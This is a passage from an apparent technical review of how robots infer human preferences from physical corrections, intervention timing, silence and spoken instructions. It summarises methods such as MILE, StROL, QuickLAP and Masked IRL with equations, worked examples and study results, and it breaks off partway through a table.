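In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Judged by reference functions for each task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so it is risky to treat every action within a correction as an improvement. The reference functions measured value for the task, not what each participant wanted, so the figures don't show how often people failed to convey their own preferences.

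### One reward model for three kinds of feedback

Mehta and Losey turned demonstrations, corrections and rankings into the same kind of comparison. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, they trained a neural network that gives each state a score between −1 and 1 and adds up the scores along a trajectory. The network starts without hand-written features and learns from three sets of comparisons:

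- A demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself, which the robot makes by adding smooth random bends.
- A correction should score higher than the stretch of motion that it replaced, and higher than distorted copies of the correction.
- A trajectory that the person ranked above another should score higher than that other one.

The robot adds the three losses together and retrains after each new piece of feedback. It then searches for the trajectory with the highest learned score, which avoids the physical trial and error of reinforcement learning.

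Ranking the correction above its distorted copies assumes that the correction is better than all of them, an assumption that comparisons were supposed to avoid. If the owner moves the cup from the keyboard to the edge of the screen, some of the copies will bend farther from the laptop. The owner would prefer those copies, but the training loss ranks them below the correction. The robot may therefore learn to move the cup only as far from the laptop as the owner pushed it before getting tired. When a correction is a partial improvement, only the comparison with the original stretch is safe.

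In simulation, a robot that received two pieces of each of the three kinds of feedback had lower regret than robots that received six pieces of only one or two kinds. Mehta and Losey then asked 15 people to teach a real seven-joint arm, with five people on each of three tasks. Their method had lower regret than two of the three other methods on every task, and than all three when the task was to keep away from the user. But none of the other methods could learn from all three kinds of feedback, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of the algorithm from the benefit of more kinds of feedback.

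A robot that learns without predefined features can also do worse than one that has the right features from the start. In another simulation, with one demonstration and 19 corrections, a coactive learner that already had all the relevant features did as well as the network on two tasks and better on the third. The network did better on two of the three tasks when the coactive learner lacked one feature, and on all three when the learner had no features.

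### Pushes that only make sense together

Adding up losses treats each correction as a separate piece of evidence. This fails in the earlier example of the bag held between two arms. The first push moves one arm towards the right basket but squeezes the bag, and only the second push restores the bag's shape.

Li, Canberk and colleagues addressed this in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* by scoring the whole series of K corrections at once. Let ξₖ be the trajectory after correction k, and aₖ the force that the person applied. For a candidate reward function R, the score is

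D = Σ λ^(K−k) R(ξₖ) − γ Σ ‖aₖ‖².

The first sum includes the reward of every intermediate trajectory, and λ sets how much the earlier ones count. The second sum subtracts the person's effort, weighted by γ. The robot then takes the likelihood of the observed corrections to be roughly exp(D − D_max), where D_max is the best score that any series of K corrections could have achieved under the same reward function.

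Comparing D with D_max solves the problem of the bag. If the person wants the bag in the right basket without squeezing it, even the best series of pushes has to squeeze it a little at first. That brief squeeze lowers D_max as well as D, so it counts only slightly against the hypothesis that the person cares about the bag.

In the experiment, nine people corrected two real robot arms five times each, and the robot had to identify the intended reward function from three candidates. Reading the corrections as a sequence gave the right answer 82% of the time. Treating them as independent gave 31%, about the same as guessing. Using only the final trajectory gave 53%, because the bag was still in the wrong shape during parts of it.

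In a simulated navigation task with 15 other participants, learning from the final trajectory worked about as well as learning from the sequence of corrections when there was one robot to correct, but its accuracy dropped significantly with two. The advantage of interpreting corrections together seems to depend on whether the person can fix everything by the end. The method also has to search for D_max in advance for each candidate reward function, which was easy with three candidates but would be harder with many features and continuous weights.

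### When people step in

Later work looked for clues in what the robot was doing before the person stepped in, which both methods largely ignore. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied the timing of an *intervention*, the moment when a person interrupts the robot to correct it. They used data from the pick-and-place experiment described earlier, which by their count had 120 participants, 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections. The participants thought the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned paths throughout.

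The researchers first trained a neural network to predict when a person would intervene, using seven measures of the robot's motion, including how well its velocity matched a natural movement to the goal, how clearly the motion revealed that goal, and how efficient the path was. The network predicted corrections better than one that used only efficiency, which represented the usual Boltzmann assumption. Removing distance to the goal from the inputs improved most of the predictions, so participants probably reacted more to how the arm moved than to how far it still had to go.

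The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the timing of the correction. Suppose the arm carries a red block and starts to veer towards the blue hole. The person is likely to intervene at that point if they want the block in the red hole, but has no reason to if they want it in the blue one. For every possible goal, the robot calculates the probability of an intervention at that moment and combines this with where the person grasped the gripper and which way they first moved it.

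Adding timing improved these early guesses when the data excluded corrections from the last tenth of the robot's path, but made them worse when the data included those corrections. It also didn't help once the person had released the gripper, since people usually let go very close to the goal. The researchers chose the weight for timing by trying several values on the same dataset, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. They also looked only at the first correction in each trial, not the sequences that Li and colleagues studied.

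### Comparisons from before and after the intervention

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned the same data into preference pairs. They needed enough motion before and after each correction, so they kept only corrections from the first 90% of the robot's planned path. That left 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total, because many participants had waited until the arm had nearly finished its motion. The results therefore describe people who stepped in fairly early.

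Comparison pairs can be built from the motion after the intervention in two ways. The trajectory-level version compares the average value of the corrected path with that of the path the robot would have taken. The timestep-level version resamples both paths to 30 points and compares them point by point.

The researchers tested two hypotheses about how a supervisor judges the robot's motion before intervening. Under the *falling-value hypothesis*, the robot's behaviour looks worse at every step until the person intervenes, so each moment is better than the next. Under the *peak-and-drop hypothesis*, the robot first seems to make progress and then deteriorates. Nobody observes the peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating where it was and retraining the value function. The researchers also tested comparing only neighbouring moments against comparing all possible pairs.

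The comparison probability is calculated much as before, but with the bell curve's cumulative distribution in place of the logistic function. The first test was goal inference, in which the model assigned probabilities to about 2,500 positions on the work surface. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far these probabilities are from the correct ones and equals zero for a perfect match. In the second test, the model predicted how many seconds remained before the person would step in. Lower numbers are better in every column. The forecasts all use nonlinear models.

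| How the pairs are built | Goal inference, linear model | Goal inference, nonlinear model | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After: whole trajectories | 1.704 | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| After: matching timesteps | 1.574 | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before: falling value, neighbouring moments | 2.095 | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before: falling value, all pairs | 2.043 | 0.216 | 1.140 |
| Before: peak-and-drop, neighbouring moments | 2.570 | 0.239 | 1.109 |
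| Before: peak-and-drop, all pairs | 2.884 | 0.500 | 1.204 |

Comparing timesteps was much better than comparing whole trajectories for finding the goal, though the whole-trajectory result varied widely between runs. The falling-value model made the best forecasts. It also found the goal fairly well without using the corrected path, so the moments before an intervention contain information about the goal.

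Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the falling-value and timestep models. The combined model had the best average score on goal inference and came second on forecasting, but it did not differ significantly from the better of the two individual models in either test. It remained accurate for participants whose corrections were not used in training.

These numbers don't show whether trajectories or timesteps work better in general. The task was to put a block in the right hole, so participants had little reason to express preferences about order or smoothness. The trajectory-level model also averaged the values of separate moments, so its only information about order came from features such as the change in velocity. The researchers gave every model the true goal of each correction during training and used the true goal in the forecasts too, but a robot in someone's home would have no such labels.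 They also never used the learned values to control a robot, so nobody yet knows whether those values would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

### What silence shows

At least half of the trials in the pick-and-place data passed without a correction. If a person who watches the robot does nothing, the robot might take this as approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a more careful interpretation. They assume that a person steps in when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do:

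P(intervene) = F(Q_person − Q_robot − c).

Q_person is the value of the action the person would take, Q_robot is the value they expect from the robot's action, and c reflects the effort of stepping in. F is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Silence then means the robot's action was good enough to leave alone, even if the person would have done something better.

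Suppose c is 1 and the robot thinks its action is worse than the person's by either 0.5 or 2. An attentive person stays silent 69% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second. If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, silence raises the probability of the smaller difference to 81%. If the person is looking away half the time, silence becomes common in both cases, and that probability rises to only 59%. The formula in *MILE* has no term for inattention, so a robot that used it with a distracted owner would become too confident that the difference was small.

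In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık trained two networks together, one for the robot's behaviour and one for what the person expects the robot to do. A real arm learned to insert a block into a tight hole with 80% success after 12 supervised attempts, starting from a policy that could not complete the task. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural classifier. *MILE* also did well in simulation, but the simulated people intervened according to its own formula, which gave it an advantage.

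A fixed c also does not account for the robot's track record, which influenced whether people stepped in during the pick-and-place experiment by Wang and colleagues. The participants expected a bonus for every successful trial, a reason to step in that a person at home would not have. A lack of correction at home may therefore be even weaker evidence of approval.

Silence can also mean that the person is waiting. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that someone may let a robot make a recoverable mistake before taking over, and that their model misses this because it uses only the current state. The falling-value hypothesis fits such cases better because it assumes that the moments before an intervention get steadily worse, instead of being equally acceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald found that the falling-value model's forecasts got worse when they shuffled the preceding values. That suggests people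 respond to a trend, although shuffling also hides which value is the most recent.

A person who says nothing may still react visibly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the faces of people watching an agent perform a task badly. A neural network trained on these recordings could infer which events were better or worse for the task, and could also use facial reactions to evaluate a robot arm's trajectories in a different setting. The method needs a camera pointed at the person, and it doesn't work if the person isn't watching the robot.

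## Working out which part of a push was intended

To compare trajectories, the robot needs both its own and the person's. But someone who pushes a moving arm supplies only a force at one moment, so the robot must first infer a trajectory from the push. It must also finish the comparison while it is still carrying the cup. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan published a method for this in two conference papers in 2017 and 2018, then combined the papers in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the source of the cup-and-laptop simulation described earlier.

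### From a force to a trajectory

The robot first turns the force into the trajectory that the person seems to want:

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹U.

Here ξ is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ′ is the corrected one. U holds the person's force at the current moment and zeros at all other moments, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A determines how the bend spreads. Losey and colleagues link each waypoint to the ones before and after it and keep both ends of the path in place. With five waypoints between a fixed start and goal, a push that moves the middle one by 6 centimetres also moves its two neighbours by 4 centimetres and the outer two by 2. Without the links, the push would move only the middle waypoint and leave a spike in the path.

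The robot treats this bent path only as evidence and discards it after updating its weights.

### From a trajectory to new weights

For any candidate set of weights, the noisily rational model gives the probability that the person would want the bent path:

P(ξ′ | ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ′) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²).

Here λ sets the balance between reward and the effort of a large change. To turn this expression into a probability, the robot would have to sum it over every trajectory the person might have wanted, and repeat the sum for every candidate set of weights. Losey and colleagues instead approximate the sum with Laplace's method, which uses a bell curve around the robot's own plan. The probability is then roughly proportional to exp(R(ξ′) − R(ξ) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²).

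The effort term is the same for all candidate weights, so it drops out when the robot looks for the best ones. The remaining difference in reward can grow without limit as the weights get larger. To prevent that, the robot starts with a bell-curve belief centred on its initial weights, which makes extreme values unlikely. The best estimate is then

w ← w + η[Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)],

where η is the variance of that initial belief. A robot that starts out less certain of its weights therefore takes bigger steps.

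This is the perceptron update with a step size. The update no longer includes a term for effort, so the robot learns less from a light push than from a heavy one only because the light push bends its path less.

After each update, the robot replans its trajectory from start to goal and follows the new plan with impedance control. Replanning from the arm's current position would save computation, but the arm would then stop resisting the person's hand. Without that resistance, people can't easily feel where the planned path lies or whether they need to keep pushing.

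### The cost of a fast answer

Ideally, the robot would consider every possible preference and anticipate the pushes that might follow each of its movements. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, because the person's weights stay hidden while the robot acts. Solving it exactly takes far too long for an arm in motion.

Losey and colleagues simplify the problem by planning as though the weights will become known at the next moment, so the robot never moves just to learn something and never relies on the person's help. They also keep a single best guess of the weights instead of a probability distribution, and plan one trajectory instead of working out the best action for every possible position.

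In a simulation with a point robot and two candidate weights, the fast method had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that kept the full distribution. But both methods planned as though the weights were about to become known, so the comparison doesn't show what a robot loses by never exploring.

The fast method also did well with people. In the ten-person study described earlier, the robot's motions came significantly closer to the desired ones when it learned from pushes than when it only yielded to them under impedance control. Participants rated the robot on a seven-point scale:

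| Participants' rating (higher is better) | Yields without learning | Learns from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was predictable | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode", which is understandable because one push can change the plan for the whole remaining path.

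### Updating one weight at a time

The robot in that study had only one unknown weight per task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. A robot learning several weights can, because of *feature coupling*, where one movement changes several features at once. Some of this coupling is geometric, since a detour lengthens the path however carefully the person pushes, and some comes from the difficulty of steering a heavy arm. The update above treats every feature change as intended.

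Losey and colleagues therefore tested a second rule, which updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. They call it *one-at-a-time* learning and the ordinary update *all-at-once* learning. The two-task example from the discussion of coactive learning shows the difference. Its first correction increased clearance from the laptop by 0.2 and path length by 0.1. Starting from weights of zero with a step size of 1, the two rules give:

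| Rule | Weight on clearance | Weight on length | Choice in task one | Choice in task two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 0.2 | 0.1 | Far path (best) | Long path (worst) |
| One-at-a-time | 0.2 | 0 | Far path (best) | Three-way tie |

The person's true weights are 1 and −0.5, so neither robot has learned that length is bad, but only the all-at-once robot has wrongly learned that it is good. If the one-at-a-time robot breaks the tie in task two at random, its reward is on average about 0.12 below the best possible, compared with 0.25 for the all-at-once robot.

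The rule assumes that the person wants to change exactly one weight. In principle, the robot should calculate how its best trajectory would shift if each weight changed, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long during motion, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then only has to find the feature that the push changed most. This shortcut is weakest when geometry links two features, as when a higher weight on clearance also produces longer paths.

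Which feature changes most also depends on the units. If the robot recorded length in units ten times smaller, the change in length would be 1 instead of 0.1, and the rule would pick length. Losey and colleagues scale their features to have the same sensitivity, which a designer would need to do for every new feature.

### When the largest change is misleading

Learning about one feature at a time can fail when the person means to change two. Suppose the arm carries a cup too high and at an angle, and the owner lowers and straightens it in one movement. If closeness to the table rises by 0.3 and uprightness by 0.2, the robot learns only about height, because height changed more. It then plans a lower path with the cup still tilted, and the owner has to correct it again. But the robot updates at every time step, so it can learn about the tilt later in the same push if the tilt is then changing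 more than the height.

The rule does more harm when the side effect is larger than the intended change. In the two-feature example, a push that adds 0.2 of clearance and 0.3 of length still raises the person's true reward by 0.05. But a one-at-a-time robot would wrongly conclude from it that the person likes long paths, and would learn nothing about the laptop. When two features change equally, as when the earlier push moved the cup away from both the laptop and its owner, the rule gives no good basis for choosing between them.

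Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. The rules performed identically when the simulated person pushed perfectly. The researchers then simulated someone who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body by mistake. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot.

Twelve people then taught a real seven-joint arm with both rules. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants saw the desired motion beforehand and knew which rule the robot was using. The table compares one-at-a-time learning with all-at-once learning.

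| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final error in height | Larger | Smaller |
| Final error in cup angle | Smaller | Smaller |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force spent on corrections | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The rule assumes that a person intends a single change, yet it had a clearer advantage when two things were wrong than when only one was. Losey and colleagues suggest that this is because the task with two errors was harder to teach. In the easier task, the rule preserved the cup's angle, which was already right, but slowed learning about the height. Learning may have slowed because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the wrong weight.

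Unlike the simulated person, the participants did not save any effort with one-at-a-time learning. They thought the robot interpreted their corrections better with this method and left them fewer mistakes to undo, although knowing which rule was in use may have influenced their answers. The study provides evidence that one-at-a-time learning can reduce unintended lessons when there are two features to fix, but little evidence about robots with dozens of features, some of them hard for people to understand.

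### Taking smaller steps when the robot is sure

Both rules use the same step size for every weight, even if the robot already knows one of them well. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the fixed step with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement according to the uncertainty of each. If the weight stays constant between corrections, the step size for a single weight is

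K = PH / (PH² + N).

P is the robot's uncertainty about the weight, expressed as a variance. N is the amount of noise in the person's corrections, and H measures how much the best trajectory's feature value changes when the weight changes. After each correction, P shrinks to (1 − KH)P, so later steps are smaller.

Suppose the robot is fairly sure how much path length matters, with P = 0.01, but very unsure how much clearance from the laptop matters, with P = 1. If H and N both equal 1 and the features don't interact, the step size is about 0.01 for length and 0.5 for clearance. A correction that added 0.2 of clearance and 0.1 of length then raises the clearance weight by 0.1 and the length weight by 0.001. The filter almost eliminates the side effect without identifying which change the person intended, but only because the robot was already fairly sure about length. If it were equally uncertain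 about both weights, it would change them in proportion to the changes in their features, as the all-at-once rule does.

Knowing P also helps the robot choose where to seek corrections. If the laptop is too far away to affect the path, H is close to zero and the robot learns almost nothing about the laptop from a push. Losey and O'Malley let the robot choose the starting position or virtual scene where the next correction should reduce its uncertainty most. It can make this choice before it knows what the correction will be. After the person stops giving corrections, the robot can also plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation above and below its estimates and preparing for the worst of them.

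In simulations with 48 arrangements of a coffee cup, a laptop and a table, the filter learned the weights more accurately than the perceptron and had lower regret. Letting the robot choose the arrangement helped most when it already knew one preference but not the other.

The filter treats each correction as a noisy attempt at the best trajectory, which is a stronger assumption than that the correction improves the trajectory. The corrections came from a simulated user, not from people, and this user deliberately violated the assumption by moving only the waypoint with the largest error. The filter can therefore tolerate at least one kind of partial correction.

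### Training the update rule on simulated mistakes

One-at-a-time learning and the Kalman filter both build in a fixed idea of how people make mistakes. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, instead train the update rule itself, using a condition from control theory for when learning moves in the right direction. Let e be the gap between the true weights and the robot's estimate, and let Δ be the change in the estimate after a push. The estimate gets closer to the truth only if

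‖Δ‖² < 2e·Δ.

The update has to point at least partly towards the true weights and must not overshoot by too much. Applying this condition to the earlier pushes shows when one-at-a-time learning helps and when it hurts. The squared distance from the true weights starts at 1.25.

| Push | After all-at-once update | After one-at-a-time update |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 clearance and 0.1 length | 1.00 | 0.89 |
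| Adds 0.2 clearance and 0.3 length | 1.28 | 1.64 |

A robot can't check this condition while it works, because it doesn't know the true weights. Mehta and colleagues therefore train it beforehand on simulated people whose weights they choose. The designer supplies a list or distribution of likely preferences and a model of how people's pushes go wrong. A neural network learns a correction term that, when added to the ordinary update, makes as many simulated pushes as possible satisfy the condition. The correction term can be no larger than the ordinary update, so it can at most double a step or cancel it.

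In one example from Mehta and colleagues, the robot expects people either to want the laptop avoided or not to care about it. Under the ordinary rule, two nearly identical pushes can teach it opposite lessons. After training, a range of similar pushes teaches it the same lesson. This makes the robot more tolerant of clumsy pushes, but Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong a correction term can prevent people from teaching preferences outside the expected ones.

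Twelve people tested StROL on a seven-joint arm that carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. The researchers compared it with one-at-a-time learning and with a method from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which learns less from pushes that the robot's known features explain poorly. StROL had significantly lower regret than either method and needed less correction time. With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections, while others kept pushing for a long time with little improvement.

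StROL had an advantage, though, because its training included the preferences behind two of the three tasks. The reported averages combine all three, so they don't show how much it helped with the unexpected one. In a robot simulation where the expected preferences were wrong, StROL did no better or worse than the ordinary update or the two methods in the user study. When the expected preferences were right but people pushed more erratically than expected, it still had lower regret. StROL should therefore help when a designer can guess what people are likely to want, but the results give little reason to expect a gain for preferences the designer didn't anticipate.

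### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies build on these methods without repeating the comparisons between them. Ngui and colleagues discuss both one-at-a-time learning and StROL, but compare their own models with a method for learning new features. Wang and Fitzgerald compare against *MILE*. The main evidence from people on one-at-a-time learning therefore still comes from two studies with 12 participants each. In the StROL study, one-at-a-time learning was one of the methods that did worse.

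In their 60-person pick-and-place study, Wang and colleagues found that the link between effort and precision depended on how the robot moved. With an incompetent robot, the link was significantly weaker when the arm exaggerated its motion to reveal its goal than when it took a short, efficient path. A single fixed λ would not capture this difference. This matters more for methods that keep the effort penalty when they compare reward functions, such as Li and colleagues' method for sequences of corrections, than for the fast updates, because in those effort drops out before the robot changes any weights.

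## Interpreting vague spoken corrections

People often speak while they push a robot's arm. With one-at-a-time learning, the robot has to guess that the person meant to change whichever feature changed most, but an owner who says "Laptop!" while pushing identifies the feature directly. An owner worried about the keyboard may just say "Stay away!", which doesn't name an object.

The push can supply part of what the words leave out. In the cup-and-laptop scene, the owner pushed the cup away from the laptop and from themselves, and closer to the table. On its own, "Stay away!" could refer to any of the three, but it probably doesn't refer to the table, because the owner pushed the cup towards it. The words also count against the rule "stay low over the table", which fitted the push. The robot still needs another correction or a question to tell whether the owner meant the laptop or themselves.

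What the push adds depends on whether the words omit the object, the relation or both:

| The owner says | What is missing | What the push adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay away!" | The object | Laptop or owner, but probably not the table |
| "Laptop!" | The relation | Farther away, not closer |
| "Careful!" | Both | Any feature that the push changed could be the reason |
| "Stay away from the laptop!" | Neither | A rough idea of how far |

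### Turning a sentence into numbers

Abi Nader and colleagues' method, QuickLAP, learns from a push and a sentence together. It sends the sentence to a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o in their experiments, along with a description of the scene, the robot's current weights and the amount by which the correction changed each feature. In one request, the model marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the sentence. In a second, it estimates how far each weight should move and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.

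Abi Nader and colleagues describe a driver who steers a car away from both a puddle and a traffic cone. If the driver says "Stay away!", the language model may mark both objects as relevant, with moderate confidence and a small shift for each. If the driver says "Stay away from cones", it marks only the cone, with high confidence and a large shift.

QuickLAP treats the proposed shift, μ, as a noisy measurement of the gap between the robot's weight and the person's true weight. The stated confidence m determines the variance of that measurement:

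σ² = k²(1 − m)² / (m + ε)².

Here k is a scaling constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.76 gives a variance of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.25 gives a variance of 9.

The relevance marks set the *prior precision* Λ, which determines how strongly the robot keeps each feature's weight near its current value. Λ is low for relevant features, so their weights can change easily, and high for the rest.

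### Combining the words with the push

Let ΔΦ be the change that the push made to a feature, and δ the change that the robot should make to that feature's weight. QuickLAP picks the δ that maximises

ΔΦ·δ − Λδ²/2 − (μ − δ)²/(2σ²).

The first term comes from the push and is the same as in the update from pushes alone. The second resists any change to the weight, and the third keeps the change close to what the language model proposed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

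δ = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

This is a weighted average of two changes. The push alone would change the weight by ΔΦ/Λ, and the words alone would change it by μ. The words count for 1/(Λσ² + 1) of the average, and the push counts for the rest.

Suppose the push increases a feature by 0.5. In the first two cases below, that feature is clearance from the laptop. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Λ | σ² | μ | Change from the push alone | Combined change |
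|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear words: "Stay away from the laptop!" | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.86 |
| Vague words: "Stay away!" | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A feature the owner didn't mention, such as path length | 100 | 9 | 0 | 0.005 | about 0.005 |

When the words are clear, the language model's proposal counts for ten elevenths of the result, and the combined change is almost four times what the push alone would produce. The push counts for nine tenths when the words are vague. The combined change is then 0.5, but only because the model's proposal happens to match the push. If the model had proposed a shift of 2 with the same low confidence, the change would have been 0.65.

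The last row deals with feature coupling. With Λ = 1, the push would raise the weight on length by 0.5, as if the owner liked long paths. The high precision reduces that increase to about a hundredth of its size. For their driving experiments, Abi Nader and colleagues list a much higher precision for unmarked features, about a million. If the language model fails to mark a feature there, the robot learns practically nothing about it from that correction, however hard the person pushes.

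The push also limits how far the words can shift the weights. To keep the weights stable, QuickLAP caps each proposed shift at five times the change the push makes in that feature. If the owner pushes the cup sideways and says "and slow down", but the push leaves the speed unchanged, the cap is zero and the robot ignores the request.

### Errors with simulated people

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on a simulated arm that had to carry an object past an obstacle. Avoiding the obstacle usually meant moving away from the goal, so the robot could wrongly infer from a push that the person didn't care about reaching the goal. They paired the pushes with six phrases, ranging from "Avoid the obstacle" to "Go left" and "AHH!". The error in the table measures how far the relative sizes of the learned weights are from those of the true weights, with zero being a perfect match.

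| What the robot learns from | Error |
|---|---|
| Pushes alone | 0.102 |
| Pushes, but only for features that the language model marks as relevant | 0.100 |
| Words alone | 0.043 |
| Pushes and words | 0.044 |

Marking the relevant features barely helped in this task. Almost all of the improvement came from the proposed shifts.

In a driving simulator, a car corrected itself after a simulated driver steered it away from traffic cones. The relevance marks helped more here, at least in the two simpler scenes:

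| Scene | Steering alone | Steering, relevant features only | Steering and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes with a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes with several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The published summary's figure for QuickLAP, an error reduction of over 70%, holds only for the first two scenes. The reduction was 23% and 35% in the two busier scenes and 56% with the arm.

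Vague phrases worked surprisingly well. Averaged over the four scenes, the error was 0.514 with steering alone, 0.277 when the driver also said "Be careful", and 0.167 when the phrase was "Steer clear of the cone". The language model could interpret "Be careful" because it also received the feature changes. When Abi Nader and colleagues withheld them, the error rose considerably.

The simulated drivers had ordinary preferences, though. They cared a lot about avoiding cones and other cars and only a little about puddles, which is what a language model would predict for any driver. The experiments therefore can't distinguish interpreting a vague phrase from predicting what most people want. A harder test would use an unusual preference, such as an owner wanting the cup kept close to the laptop because they are about to drink from it.

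### Why words alone did worse with non-experts

In a pilot study, twelve expert users then watched a motion and taught it to a simulated arm by correcting the arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. QuickLAP and the version that learned only from words both had a lower error than learning from the mouse corrections alone.

For the main study, Abi Nader and colleagues recruited 15 non-experts and had them drive a simulated car with a steering wheel. The researchers chose driving because learning to control a robot arm takes so long that it could have obscured the results. This time QuickLAP had significantly lower error than both steering alone and words alone. Participants also ranked it above both alternatives. They found it more understandable and more collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

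The update rule explains why words alone worked about as well as words and pushes together in simulation, but less well here. Removing the push from the formula leaves μ/(Λσ² + 1). In the case with clear words above, the weight then changes by 1.82 instead of 1.86, so the push hardly matters. With vague words, it changes by 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the robot learns almost nothing. The simulated phrases mostly matched the robot's features, but the non-experts said things like "move to the right lane", and the car had a feature for staying centred in its lane but none for which lane it was in. When words don't fit the features, QuickLAP can still learn from the steering.

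In the "words alone" version, the language model still received the feature changes that the correction caused. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of using the correction in the update itself. A robot that only heard the person speak would probably do worse than the "words alone" version.

Spoken corrections can also override mistaken physical ones. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Suppose the steering reduced clearance by 0.2 and the language model proposed raising the weight by 1, with Λ = 1 and σ² = 0.1. Steering alone would lower the weight by 0.2, but the combined update raises it by 0.89. Another participant said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model inferred the right word because the scene contained a cone. These are single incidents, and Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure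 how well QuickLAP handles contradictions in general.

Speech is also slower than touch. Recording the sentence took about a second, transcribing it took one or two more, and each of the two requests to the language model took between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds. The total was roughly three to six seconds, and a moving cup may have passed the laptop by then. The robot therefore still has to respond to the push immediately, though it can use the words to improve its next motion.

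### Filling in the missing words

Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, writes out the intended meaning of an incomplete instruction before it learns anything, whereas QuickLAP never does this for "Stay away!" Masked IRL learns from complete demonstrations rather than corrections, but in both cases the person moves the arm and says something incomplete.

A demonstration doesn't show what the robot would have done otherwise, so Hwang and colleagues compare it with the shortest path between the same start and end points. They give both paths and the person's instruction to a language model, GPT-5, and ask it to explain the difference. If the person said "Stay away" and the demonstrated path stays farther from the table than the shortest path, the model should return "Stay away from the table". If the person said only "Table" and the demonstrated path runs close to the table, it should return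 "Stay close to the table".

The shortest path is a somewhat artificial comparison because the person never saw it. A robot that receives corrections could instead use its own planned path, which prompted the complaint. Hwang and colleagues did not test this.

Once the instruction is clear, GPT-4o selects the relevant parts of the scene. The robot represents each moment as 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of its hand and the positions of the laptop, the person and the table. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct *relevance mask* keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and marks everything else as irrelevant.

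The robot could simply delete the irrelevant numbers, but then a single mistake in the mask would hide something important for good. Masked IRL instead adds a penalty while it trains the reward function:

L = L_demo + λ Σ (1 − gⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

L_demo measures how poorly the reward function explains the demonstrations, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. r(s) is the reward for state s, and gⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The sum covers every number in every state of the demonstrations. Suppose the person's position is irrelevant, but a state's reward drops from 0.6 to 0.2 when the program shifts that position at random. This adds 0.4 to the penalty. The robot can avoid the penalty by learning a reward that doesn't depend on where the person is standing.

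In simulation, deleting the irrelevant numbers worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks. The penalty worked with both. A reward model that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance. The poor results from deletion with the language model's masks are a reason for concern about QuickLAP, because its strict treatment of unmarked features is close to deleting them, although it gets a new set of marks with every correction.

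### How often the clarification was right

Hwang and colleagues tested the clarification step on six simple preferences: stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. On average, the language model produced a correct clarification 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is missing, so the demonstrations clearly helped. But an answer counted as correct if any of the suggested instructions matched. Each preference also involved only one feature, whereas real owners may care about the laptop and the tilt of the cup at once.

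Clearer instructions also led to better masks. The table gives *precision*, the share of marked numbers that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant numbers that the model marked. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect mask.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
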